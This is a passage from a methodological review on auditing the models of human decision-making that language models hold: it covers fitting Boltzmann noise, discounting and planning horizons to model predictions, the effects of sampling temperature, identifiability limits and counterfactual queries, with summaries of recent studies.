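| Detour | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
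| Donut shop | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Average log score | −0.71 | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| KL divergence from the agent | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action the agent took. Model A scores −0.11 when the walker takes the direct route and −2.41 when the walker takes the detour. The table shows the average of these scores, weighted by the walker's true probabilities. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities.

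Even a perfect forecaster averages −0.71 here, because the walker's choices are partly random. For an agent that always takes the best route, a perfect forecaster would score 0. Raw log scores are therefore hard to compare between agents, and KL divergence corrects for this by measuring how far the model falls short of the perfect forecaster:

KL = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p is the agent's probability for each action and q is the model's. A model that gave each of the three options a probability of one third would have a KL divergence of 0.39, so A and B both score better than that baseline.

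Accuracy would not distinguish these two models, since both give the direct route the highest probability and so both would be right 67% of the time. Their KL divergences are also similar, even though A's probabilities make the walker too consistent and B's make it too noisy. The direct route is worth 0.78 more than the detour, so A's odds of ten to one for the direct route imply a β of about 3, while B's odds of five to three imply about 0.7. The researcher also has to fit β because a score measures the size of an error but not its direction.

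KL divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the agent sometimes does. Researchers usually replace zeros with a small minimum value, which affects the result, so an audit report should state the minimum used. If a model gives the donut shop zero probability, a minimum of 0.001 adds about 0.06 to the divergence, while a minimum of 0.000001 adds about 0.20, as much as all of A's errors together.

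To check calibration separately, the researcher collects all the actions to which the model gave a probability of about 0.9 and counts how often the agent took them. If the agent took them much less than 90% of the time, the model overestimates the agent's consistency. The researcher should do this check for each agent individually. Suppose one agent takes the best option 70% of the time and another takes it 90%, and the model predicts 80% for both. If the combined data contain equal numbers of choices from each agent, the model looks perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong about both.

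### Sampling settings change the implied β

Some commercial models do not provide their token probabilities, so the researcher has to estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Even 100 answers can be too few. If the model's true probability for the donut shop is 2%, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 answers will include it.

The counts also depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the original probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule, this gives

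p_T(a | s) ∝ [exp(β Q(s, a))]^(1/T) = exp((β/T) Q(s, a))

The answers therefore look as if the model assumes β/T instead of β. A model that matches the walker exactly would assign the routes probabilities of 67%, 31% and 2%. At a temperature of 0.5, its answers would be split about 82%, 18% and less than 0.1%, as if it assumed β = 2. At a temperature of 2, they would be split 54%, 37% and 9%, as if it assumed β = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it would name the direct route every time, and a researcher might conclude that it assumes people never make mistakes.

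Multiplying the estimated β by T reverses the effect exactly only when the answer is a single token, such as a letter, and the model writes nothing before it. For longer answers, the software applies the temperature to each token rather than to the whole action, so the correction is not exact. If the model writes its likelihood as a number, as in LAIP, the temperature affects how much that number varies between runs, so multiplying by T makes no sense. Some settings also remove unlikely tokens, and no correction can recover them. The safest approach is to read the probabilities at a temperature of 1 with no tokens removed. Where that isn't possible, the researcher should keep the settings constant and report them.

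Reasoning before the answer has an even larger effect. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, navigate a grid, and interrupted its reasoning at many points to force a choice. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In half of the decisions, its preferred move stopped changing before about the midpoint of its reasoning. These were the model's own moves, but step-by-step reasoning also affects how models predict other people's gambles. An auditor who reads the probabilities after only one run of reasoning may find near certainty about a question that the model would answer differently on another run. Averaging over many runs would give a fairer estimate.

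### Telling the model how the agent chooses

A language model can score badly because it assumes people plan differently from the simulated agent, or because it cannot work out what the agent would do. To separate these explanations, the researcher asks every question in two conditions. In the told condition, the description includes how the agent plans, for example that the walker looks only four steps ahead. In the untold condition, it refers to the agent only as "a person". The situation, reward and beliefs are the same in both.

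The told condition tests whether the model can compute the agent's behaviour, and the untold condition tests what it assumes by default.

| Told the planner | Told only "a person" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good score | Good score | The model expects people to act roughly like this agent |
| Good score | Poor score | The model can predict this agent but expects people to act differently |
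| Poor score | Poor score | The model may be unable to do the calculation, so the result reveals little about its assumptions |
| Poor score | Good score | The model's default happens to match the agent, and it is not using the description |

A model can score poorly in the untold condition without making a mistake, because "a person" need not behave like any particular simulated agent. A poor score is informative if the model can predict several agents correctly when told their planners, and its default answers are closer to some of those agents than to others.

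If the model fails in the told condition, the researcher can make the task easier by also stating the value of each option: 7.96 for the direct route, 7.18 for the detour and 4.07 for the near donut shop. The model then only has to turn values into probabilities. If it succeeds, it had trouble planning the routes. If it still fails, it cannot apply the choice rule, and its answers in the untold condition are weak evidence about the β it attributes to people.

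Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, found failures that such a control could catch. They gave four language models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and between 10% and 100% of an agent's actions, and asked for a likelihood for each goal. In one set of problems, the agent rearranged stacks of blocks and the list contained about 20 goals on average. The baseline was a conventional program that counts how many of the necessary steps towards each goal the agent has completed.

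Given 10% of the actions, GPT-4o identified the right goal in 44.3% of problems, almost the same as the conventional program's 44.8%. Given all of the actions, the program reached 98.8% and GPT-4o only 44.8%. GPT-5.4 improved from 47.3% to 78.5%, and the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B from 67.3% to 96.9%. Qwen 3.5-9B reached only 24.5% even with all of the actions, and often returned an empty answer.

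Both GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes gave every goal the same likelihood. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B correctly identified an observed action as impossible given the actions listed before it, and concluded that it could not infer anything. The agent had taken other steps that made the action possible, but the researchers left them out, and the prompt did not mention that steps might be missing. In another case, GPT-4o gave equal scores even though its explanation included facts that favoured some goals over others.

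Equal likelihoods are a particular problem for an audit because they look exactly like β = 0. A researcher who fitted the Boltzmann model to them would conclude that the language model expects people to act at random, when it may have misunderstood the question or not attempted it. Standard accuracy scores can also hide the problem. Gusmão and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the true goal was among those tied for the highest score, so a model that gave every goal the same likelihood would always be marked correct. Given 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B returned an average of 4.9 top-scoring goals and the conventional program returned 1.3, which explains at least some of GPT-OSS-20B's lead in accuracy.

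Another reason for caution is that a model may have reasonable expectations about each action but fail to add up the evidence. GPT-4o's conclusions matched the optimal model well with LAIP, when it judged one hypothesis at a time and code combined the answers, but poorly without it, when GPT-4o had to do everything at once. The comparison is only suggestive, because the restaurant and planning tasks differ.

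A model can also have the right information and not use it. Okcu and colleagues tested for this in the grid study, which concerns the model's own decisions rather than its expectations about people. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activations to estimate where it believed it was, and its past moves to estimate what it valued. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not choosing the best move according to those estimates. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 before the model reasoned and 0.268 afterwards. The estimated beliefs became vaguer after reasoning, so greater certainty about its position does not seem to explain the smaller gap.

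The size of the gap is uncertain. On situations held back from the fitting, the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also estimated the values separately for the two stages, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported when asked that a wall blocked the way, but still chose to walk into it. A model in the told condition could likewise restate the walker's planner perfectly and then give probabilities that don't reflect it, so the researcher should score the probabilities and not the model's explanation of them.

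In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities models state match the choices they make. This study, too, concerns the models' own decisions, in this case medical diagnoses. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, each on four sets of patients, for 16 combinations.

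If a stated probability reflects all the information the model has about a patient, the model's decision should not add any information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 40% probability of illness but diagnoses only one group. If that group turns out to be ill more often, the model used information missing from the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found that the decisions added information in all 16 combinations, though usually a modest amount. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

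The second test was whether decisions shifted steadily towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations. Six were consistent with a weaker version, in which decisions sometimes stayed the same, and in one (Llama 4 Scout on children with fever) decisions moved in the wrong direction. Neither test requires an assumption about how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, but a model that passes both could still be misreporting its beliefs.

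A researcher can adapt this design to predictions about other people. The researcher asks the model for the probability that Maria opens the fridge, asks it in a fresh conversation what Maria will do next, and repeats both questions for many simulated agents. If the predicted actions help forecast what the agents do even after accounting for the stated probabilities, the stated probabilities leave out information that the predicted actions contain. The researcher should then audit whichever kind of answer the working system uses.

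## Fitting the noise level, planning horizon and biases

Once the researcher has usable probabilities from a language model, they look for the planner that comes closest to producing them. That planner's noise level, planning horizon and biases are the attributed parameters, meaning the ones that the language model's probabilities imply for people. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose several families of planners. A family is a formula with free parameters, such as a Boltzmann agent with unknown β and γ.
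2. For many settings of those parameters, compute the probability of every action in every audit question.
3. In each family, find the setting whose probabilities are closest to the language model's.
4. Compare the fitted planners on questions that played no part in the fitting.
5. Report an interval for each parameter, and say which parameters can trade off against each other.

For step 3, the researcher can use KL divergence again, summed over all questions:

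loss(θ) = Σ q(a) ln [q(a) / p_θ(a)]

Here q is the language model's probability for an action and p_θ is the planner's probability under the parameters θ. Their roles are reversed from the scoring stage, because the language model's answers are now the data and the researcher fits the planner to them. If the researcher has only sampled answers, q is the share of answers that chose each action, and minimising the loss gives the usual maximum-likelihood estimate. With two or three parameters, a computer can try every combination on a fine grid.

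### One answer fits many planners

Suppose a person can take 6 points now or 10 points after d steps. For a Boltzmann agent with a constant discount factor, the log-odds of waiting are β(10γ^d − 6). The researcher asks about a delay of three steps, and the language model gives a probability of 0.784 that the person waits.

This answer gives one equation with two unknowns, β and γ, so many combinations fit it. A planner with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 fits, since 10 × 0.9³ − 6 = 1.29, and log-odds of 1.29 correspond to a probability of 0.784. A planner with β = 0.32 and γ = 1, which doesn't discount at all but is noisy enough to take the smaller reward about a fifth of the time, fits equally well. So does one with β = 0.50 and γ = 0.95, as do all the combinations in between.

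A second question, with a delay of one step, distinguishes the two planners. The discounting planner waits with probability 0.953. The planner without discounting still waits with probability 0.784, because delay doesn't affect its choice. If the language model answers 0.95, the researcher can rule out noise alone as the explanation.

Curved utility is a third explanation. People may value 10 points at less than 10/6 of the value of 6 points. If value grows with the square root of the amount, for instance, the log-odds of waiting are β(√10 γ^d − √6). A planner with β = 5.5 and γ = 0.947 then waits with probability 0.953 when the delay is one step and 0.784 when it is three, matching the planner with linear utility, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Testing more delays barely helps to tell the two planners apart, because their probabilities never differ by more than about 0.06. The obvious control, a choice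 between 6 and 10 points with no delay, doesn't separate them either, since the curved planner picks 10 with probability 0.981 and the linear one with probability 0.982.

The researcher needs a question in which delay plays no part and curvature matters a lot. A gamble does this: 6 points for certain, or a coin flip for 14 points or nothing, with both paid at once. The planner with straight utility takes the gamble with probability 0.73, because its average payoff is 7. The planner with square-root utility takes it with probability 0.04. (This assumes that the person treats a 50% chance as a 50% chance. If the researcher suspects otherwise, distorted probabilities become a fourth explanation and need questions of their own.)

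The table adds two planners that match the answer at three steps. One looks only four steps ahead, and the other is a hyperbolic discounter, for whom a reward d steps away keeps 1/(1 + 0.124d) of its value. Each cell gives the probability of choosing the later reward or, in the last column, the coin flip.

| Planner | 6 now or 10 after 1 step | 6 now or 10 after 3 steps | 6 now or 10 after 6 steps | 6 after 20 steps or 10 after 26 | 6 for certain or a coin flip for 14 |
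|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.32, no discounting | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| β = 0.32, horizon of 4 steps | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| β = 1, hyperbolic | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| β = 5.5, γ = 0.947, square-root utility | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

A short horizon shows up as a sudden drop between two delays, whereas discounting produces a gradual decline. The drop may be hard to see in practice, because if a language model's predictions reflect a mix of people who look two, four and eight steps ahead, its average answer will fall in stages, much as it would with discounting. The fourth question identifies the hyperbolic discounter, who prefers 6 now to 10 after six steps but prefers to wait when both rewards are 20 steps further off. No constant γ produces this reversal.

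The planner with square-root utility has the highest β in the table but doesn't choose the most consistently. Its β is high because the square root shrinks the difference between 10 and 6 from 4 units to 0.7. Values of β are comparable only between planners that measure utility in the same units.

### Held-out questions and intervals

A family with more parameters nearly always fits the original answers better, even if the extra parameters describe nothing real. Testing each family on held-out questions guards against this. Suppose the researcher fits each family to the one-step and three-step questions, then asks the other three. Answers of about 0.43, 0.66 and 0.73 would favour the hyperbolic family, although the constant-discount family fitted the first two answers just as well. The held-out questions should differ in substance from the ones used for fitting, because a reworded copy of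 a fitted question is an easy test for any family.

The width of the interval around a fitted parameter depends on how the researcher obtained the probabilities. If they come from 100 sampled answers to the three-step question, the 95% interval for β runs from about 0.6 to 1.4, even if the researcher already knows that γ is 0.9. Probabilities read directly from the tokens don't have this sampling error, but they still change with the wording and the choice of situations. The researcher can estimate this variation by drawing random sets of situations (with all their rewordings) from the audit, refitting the planner to each set, and recording how much the parameters vary. Drawing individual answers instead would make the interval too narrow, because rewordings of the same situation are not independent evidence.

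### Fits to models' own choices about delay

Most published fits of this kind measure language models' own patience. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 some months later. For each delay, the researchers found the delayed sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted a constant-discount curve and a hyperbolic curve to the results. The hyperbolic curve closely matched GPT-4o's choices, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. The main analysis left out models whose choices did not form a consistent curve.

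That exclusion may matter a good deal. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. Under any standard discounting formula, the chance of waiting should rise with the payment and fall with the delay. Most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not show this pattern. A program will still return a best-fitting γ for such answers, so the researcher should plot them before fitting anything.

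*EconEvals* (2025) has two safeguards worth copying. It scores the reliability of each fitted interest rate by how well a single rate explains the model's choices. It also runs a control in which the prompt states the interest rate to use, much like the told condition described earlier.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave models a standard 27-question test of patience and fitted a daily hyperbolic discount rate to their answers. The models' rates were between 0.0016 and 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for human controls. At those rates, a reward a month away keeps 93% to 95% of its value for the models and 72% for the people. When told to answer as a heroin user, the smaller of two Qwen models reached 0.0041, still far below the rate for the ordinary human controls. An auditor shouldn't use these figures as estimates of what models expect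 of people, because the same models might still predict human impatience correctly if asked about it.

A model can also answer one kind of question as if it were the other. After answering questions about its own time preference, a model in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) wrote that it had no such preference and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". This explanation is doubtful evidence, since the model also described an increase from 14 to 20 cents as about 30% (it is 43%). Still, a model asked about "you" may sometimes predict what people would do, and perhaps the reverse happens too. Asking both versions of every question would show how far the answers differ.

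### A joint model of preferences and imperfect choice

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) present the most complete estimator so far in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They fitted what a language model values and how imperfectly it pursues those values at the same time. They were concerned that a model might contribute little to a shared project because it is selfish, discounts future benefits, or fails to plan ahead. A researcher who assumes perfect planning would attribute low contributions in all three cases to selfishness.

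The models played three games with a partner who followed a fixed rule stated in the prompt. Each game lasted one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In a public goods game, the number was a contribution that raised the players' total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. In a collective-risk game, players risked losing part of their tokens if their joint contribution fell below a threshold. In a common-pool game, the number was the effort spent extracting a shared resource that could collapse. Each game also had an environmental outcome that never affected earnings.

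The planner has five parameters and the utility function has four: a weight on money, the share of that weight given to the partner's money, a weight on inequality and a weight on the environment.

- β is the noise parameter.
- γ is the discount factor, which they write as δ.
- ω is the probability that the player looks only at the current round instead of planning to the end of the game.
- b is a tendency to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it if b is negative.
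- ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the player picks any action at random.

They combine as follows:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) p_full(a | s) + ω p_one(a | s)] + ε / n

where n is the number of actions, and p_full and p_one are the Boltzmann probabilities, adjusted for repetition, under full planning and one-round planning. Discounting and one-round planning differ because a discounter gives the future a reduced weight in every decision, while a player with ω = 0.3 ignores it in three decisions out of ten and plans fully in the rest. Lapses and Boltzmann noise also leave different traces. Boltzmann mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, but a player who lapses 10% of the time between two options picks the worse one at least 5% of the time, however bad it is.

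Abels and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played both without instructions about what to value and under 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment. For every combination of game, model and persona, they ran 100 scenarios ten times each to measure how much the choices vary, and another 400 once each to cover more situations. This adds up to about 315,000 games.

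They estimated all nine parameters with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for each parameter and show which parameters can offset one another. To test the fits, they divided the scenarios into four groups, fitted the parameters to three and predicted choices in the fourth. They kept all repetitions of a scenario in the same group, along with variants that differed only in the environmental stakes.

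The joint model predicted held-out choices better than three alternatives: a perfect planner with the persona's intended preferences, a version that kept those preferences and fitted only the five planner parameters, and a version that fitted the preferences but assumed almost perfect planning. Fitting the preferences and fitting the planner parameters therefore both improve prediction. The comparisons do not show which planner parameters matter, because none of them removes only discounting or only one-round planning. The paper reports the fitted preferences in detail but does not appear to report the fitted β, γ and ω, or a recovery test on simulated players.

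The personas provide a partial check on the fitted preferences. Across the three games, the correlation between intended and fitted weights was between 0.87 and 0.92. Extreme instructions were clearly reflected in the estimates, but intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced nearly identical average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. For the purely environmental persona, whose intended environmental weight was 1, the estimate averaged 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. It is unclear from these data whether the models followed the instruction less closely in the common-pool game or the estimator recovered the weight less well.

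Parameters fitted in one game also predicted choices in the others, usually at least as accurately as a perfect planner that knew the persona's instructions. Preferences fitted to standard questionnaires transferred less well. Without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the partner's in the questionnaires, but almost no weight to the partner's in the games. The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. If an audit fits a planner to only one question format, the result may not apply to others.

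### From a model's own choices to its predictions about people

An auditor could use almost the same estimator. The question would describe another person and state what that person values, which fixes the preference parameters and leaves only the planner parameters to fit. Abels and colleagues already ran this version when they held preferences at the persona's intended values, although their personas described those values in words, while an audit can give them as numbers.

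Fixing the preferences also removes the trade-off between β and the scale of the rewards. Abels and colleagues deal with this trade-off by making the preference weights sum to one. In an audit, the points stated in the question set the scale.

The priors would also have to change, because Abels and colleagues chose ones that favour consistent, far-sighted players. Their prior on β puts about two thirds of its weight above 20, where a player who cares only about money chooses an option worth one extra token by odds of more than seven to one. That may be reasonable for a study of preferences, but an audit measures how consistent a language model expects people to be, so a prior that favours consistency would partly determine the result. A wider prior would be safer, and the researcher should check that the conclusions hold under a different one.

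Most importantly, the meaning of β changes. In the games, it describes how much one player's choices vary, but when a language model predicts what "a person" will do, β also reflects the model's uncertainty about what kind of person this is. Suppose the model predicts that 78% of people would wait for the 10 points every time and 22% would take the 6 points every time. It would give waiting a probability of 0.78, and the researcher would fit a moderate β, even though the model predicts no noise in any individual's choices.

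The researcher can test this by adding that the same person faced the same choice yesterday and waited. If the model's 0.78 reflects noise in a person's choices, its answer should stay at 0.78, because yesterday's choice adds no information about someone whose reward and planner are fixed. If the 0.78 reflects a mix of two types of people, the answer should rise to nearly 1. An answer in between would suggest some of both, and the researcher could fit a mixture of planners instead of a single one.

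### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

All of this relies on stating the reward in the question. Otherwise, as with the simulated agents earlier, any reward can explain the behaviour when paired with some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a planner p as any function that turns a reward R into a policy π, a complete description of what the person does in every situation. One such planner returns the person's policy π whatever the reward is. Then p(R) = π for every R, so even perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour rules out no reward.

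Consider someone who always waits for the 10 points. An ordinary explanation is that this person wants points and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann describe other explanations that fit just as perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and waits because the planner returns "wait" for any reward.
- The person gets a reward for each action simply because it is the one they take, and points are irrelevant.
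- The person hates points and plans as badly as possible, and so always ends up with the most.

Preferring the simplest explanation may favour these absurd ones over a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for the first two explanations needs little more than the list of the person's actions. The third only adds two minus signs to the ordinary explanation, one for the reward and one for the planner. A realistic account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

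This second argument is less secure than the theorem. It depends on the programming language used to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about realistic accounts as a conjecture, supported mostly by qualitative arguments. They also note that people routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable plan, and that a program would need such assumptions too.

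Shah and colleagues saw this problem when their network learned the planner and the rewards together without first learning to imitate an optimal agent. Acting on the rewards it inferred earned 2.6% of the maximum on average, compared with 86.4% when the network started from optimal planning. Yet the network without that start was better at predicting what the agents would do on new maps. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the other network. A fit can therefore predict answers to held-out questions well without correctly separating goals from biases.

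More varied observations help only if the observer already knows roughly how the person plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews such results. For example, an observer can recover rewards up to a constant by watching an agent in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects. Watching experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the rewards and the discount factor. According to the review, beliefs are also easier to identify when the reward is known, such as when a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise.

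An audit starts from this easier position because the researcher states both the reward and the belief. This rules out explanations in which the person wants nothing or hates points. The researcher also has to vary the reward to rule out a planner that ignores it. If the language model's answer moves from 0.78 towards zero when the reward drops from 10 points to 5, the model is not using a planner that returns "wait" whatever the reward.

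The language model may still add its own assumptions to the stated reward, such as that the person dislikes waiting or that 10 points are worth less than twice as much as 5. The second possibility is why curved utility had to be one of the candidate planners. The researcher can reduce this problem by stating in the question that points are all the person cares about and that each is worth the same. Any finite set of answers also fits countless planners that agree on those questions but differ on others. To generalise, the researcher has to assume that the language model attributes the same planner to people in similar situations, much as Shah and colleagues assumed that their agents planned in the same way on similar maps. Fitting planners separately to answers about money and answers about food would test that assumption.

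### When no family is right

A language model doesn't contain a Boltzmann formula, so every family is wrong to some degree. The fitted parameters describe the member of the family that comes closest to the language model's answers. If those answers are 0.953 at a delay of one step and 0.784 at three, the best fit without discounting is a β of 0.47, which predicts 0.868 at both delays. The fitted β rises to 1 when the family includes discounting.

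Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested what fitted parameters mean in this situation. Their main study compared people and language models on bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. They fitted a choice rule from research on people:

P(k) ∝ exp(β [Q_k + φ S_k + ρ · repeat_k])

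Q_k is the estimated payoff of option k, and S_k is the uncertainty about it. A positive φ means the player seeks uncertain options, and ρ is the player's tendency to repeat the last choice. The variable repeat_k is 1 for the option chosen last time and 0 for the others. The paper calls the fitted values a projection of behaviour onto these parameters.

To see whether the projection made sense, they applied the rule to simple algorithms that work in a different way. The epsilon-greedy algorithm picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise chooses the one with the best average payoff so far. It ignores uncertainty, so an accurate description would have φ = 0. The table shows some of the fitted values from a task with two options and 300 rounds. It also includes the product βφ, which is the actual weight of uncertainty in the formula.

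| Random choices (ε) | Fitted β | Fitted φ | βφ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 27.1 | 0.3 |

The noise parameter β fell at every step as the algorithm became more random, so it ranked the algorithms correctly even though none of them used the Boltzmann rule. By contrast, φ is misleading if taken literally. It would mean that the algorithm avoids uncertainty when ε is 0.1 and strongly seeks it when ε is 0.9. Much of the value at 0.9 comes from dividing by a tiny β, as the product of β and φ shows.

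The intervals did not reveal the problem. The estimate of 27.1 had a standard deviation of 2.1, so its 95% interval lies far from zero. But an interval measures how precisely the data locate the best member of a family of models, not whether the family is right. Parameter recovery has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues recovered their parameters accurately from simulated players, but they had simulated those players with the same rule they were fitting.

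A projection also depends on the task. The upper confidence bound algorithm adds a bonus for uncertain options, so φ should be positive. The fitted φ was 1.4 in a task with two options but −10.0 in a task with four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The sign may have changed because the algorithm's bonus depends on how often it has tried an option, whereas the S in the fitted rule also grows as payoffs drift. An auditor who fits a bias on a single type of question could also get its direction wrong.

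When a system uses the fitted planner to infer what people want, an error in the discount factor γ does more harm than an error in β. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that none of the standard models of choice is robust to a wrong γ. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extended this to a wide class of models, for which even a tiny error in γ removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is close to the true one. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an observer who uses the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still ranks courses of action correctly, because the error only rescales the inferred rewards.

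These results assume that the observer knows the person's exact action probabilities. With only a few observed choices, an inflated β still makes the observer overconfident, as the example with β = 1 and β = 4 showed. The choice of family also affects accuracy. *Human irrationality* compared an observer who knew a simulated person's type of irrationality with one who always assumed Boltzmann noise. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than the differences between the types did.

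A researcher can't avoid misspecification, but can measure it. The language model's answers vary when a question is reworded, and no planner can be expected to predict that variation. If the best planner family's error on held-out answers is about as large as that variation, its parameters are a fair description of what the model assumes about people. If the error is much larger, the researcher should look at which questions it comes from. A planner that fits small stakes and fails on large ones may need a lapse rate, and one that fails only when the person has to notice something may need an attention bias. If no addition reduces the error to about the level of the rewording variation, the researcher can still use β to rank language models on the same questions, but shouldn't report it as the noise level that a model attributes to people.

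## Changing one fact at a time with counterfactual queries

A counterfactual query repeats a question with one fact changed and everything else held fixed. It is useful because planners that give the same answer to the original question often give different answers to the changed one.

Suppose Maria is walking through a park to a café for lunch. Lunch is worth 15 points, and the main path to the café takes nine steps. After three steps the path passes a gate, and one step beyond the gate is a stand selling snacks worth 5 points. The gate only opens outwards, so anyone who leaves for a snack can't get back in and misses lunch. A quieter path avoids the gate but takes 11 steps.

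If a language model predicts that Maria will go for the snack, the researcher learns little about its assumptions. Maria may look only four steps ahead and never consider lunch. She may be a naive hyperbolic discounter, who sets out for lunch and gives in at the gate. Or she may not know about the gate and expect to have both. All three planners choose the snack with certainty, but they respond differently to changes in the story.

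The table gives the chance that Maria goes for the snack. The moved stand is outside another one-way gate, still four steps from where she starts but in the opposite direction from the café. The lengthened quiet path is 16 steps instead of 11.

| What the language model assumes about Maria | Original story | Move the stand | Lengthen the quiet path | Tell her about the gate | Double all rewards |
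|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-noisy (β = 0.3) | 10% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| Fixed error rate (picks at random 30% of the time) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Short horizon (four steps) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Naive discounter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sophisticated discounter | 0%, takes the quiet path | 0%, takes the main path | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaware of the gate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

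The noisy, error-prone and unaware walkers discount by 0.95 per step, and the two hyperbolic discounters by 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps to the reward. At the start, the naive discounter values lunch at 1.5 and the snack at 1.0. At the gate, lunch is worth about 2.1 and the snack 2.5, so she gives in. If the stand is moved to the other side of the park, she never gets close to it and reaches the café. The sophisticated discounter takes the quiet path when lunch is 11 steps away, because it is worth 1.25 to her. If lunch is 16 steps away, it is worth only 0.88, and she goes for the snack on purpose.

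Doubling the rewards separates the two kinds of error, since it makes Boltzmann mistakes rarer and leaves a fixed error rate unchanged. (If the language model assumes curved utility, the Boltzmann errors will fall by a smaller amount.)

None of the four changes affects the short-sighted walker, so the researcher needs a fifth. If the café is only four steps from the start, the short-sighted walker sees it and goes to lunch, while the walker who doesn't know about the gate still goes for the snack first.

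Comparing answers before and after a change can also cancel out habits that have nothing to do with choice. Suppose the language model assumes the noisy planner but favours whichever option the question mentions last, which adds 1 to the log-odds of the snack against the main path. The log-odds should be −1.61, but the model's answer gives −0.61, and a researcher who fitted β to that answer alone would get 0.11 instead of 0.3. After doubling, they should be −3.23, but the model gives −2.23. The shift between the two versions is −1.61 with or without the habit, so it gives the right β. This only works if the habit is equally strong in both versions.

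Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for tests of this kind in general, although their subject is how AI agents themselves behave. In their terms, a score fails to identify a property if two agents can get the same score but differ in that property. A behavioural test adds a measurement that differs whenever the property does. In the park example, the score is the prediction in the original story and the property is the kind of planner. The added measurement is how far the prediction shifts when the stand moves, which is 100 points for the naive discounter and zero for the short-sighted walker.

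An already fitted planner predicts the size of each shift as well as its direction. The researcher should write these predictions down before asking the new questions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses a similar check on models' own decisions. It predicts how much a model's losses would fall if a prompt changed only the model's beliefs or only its costs, and compares this prediction with the actual fall.

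### GPT-4o and the theory behind its predictions

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic published use of this approach. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and use them to predict behaviour. The researchers tested whether GPT-4o has a theory in the strict sense, meaning one causal model that links mental states to actions in every situation, even if it differs from the one humans use.

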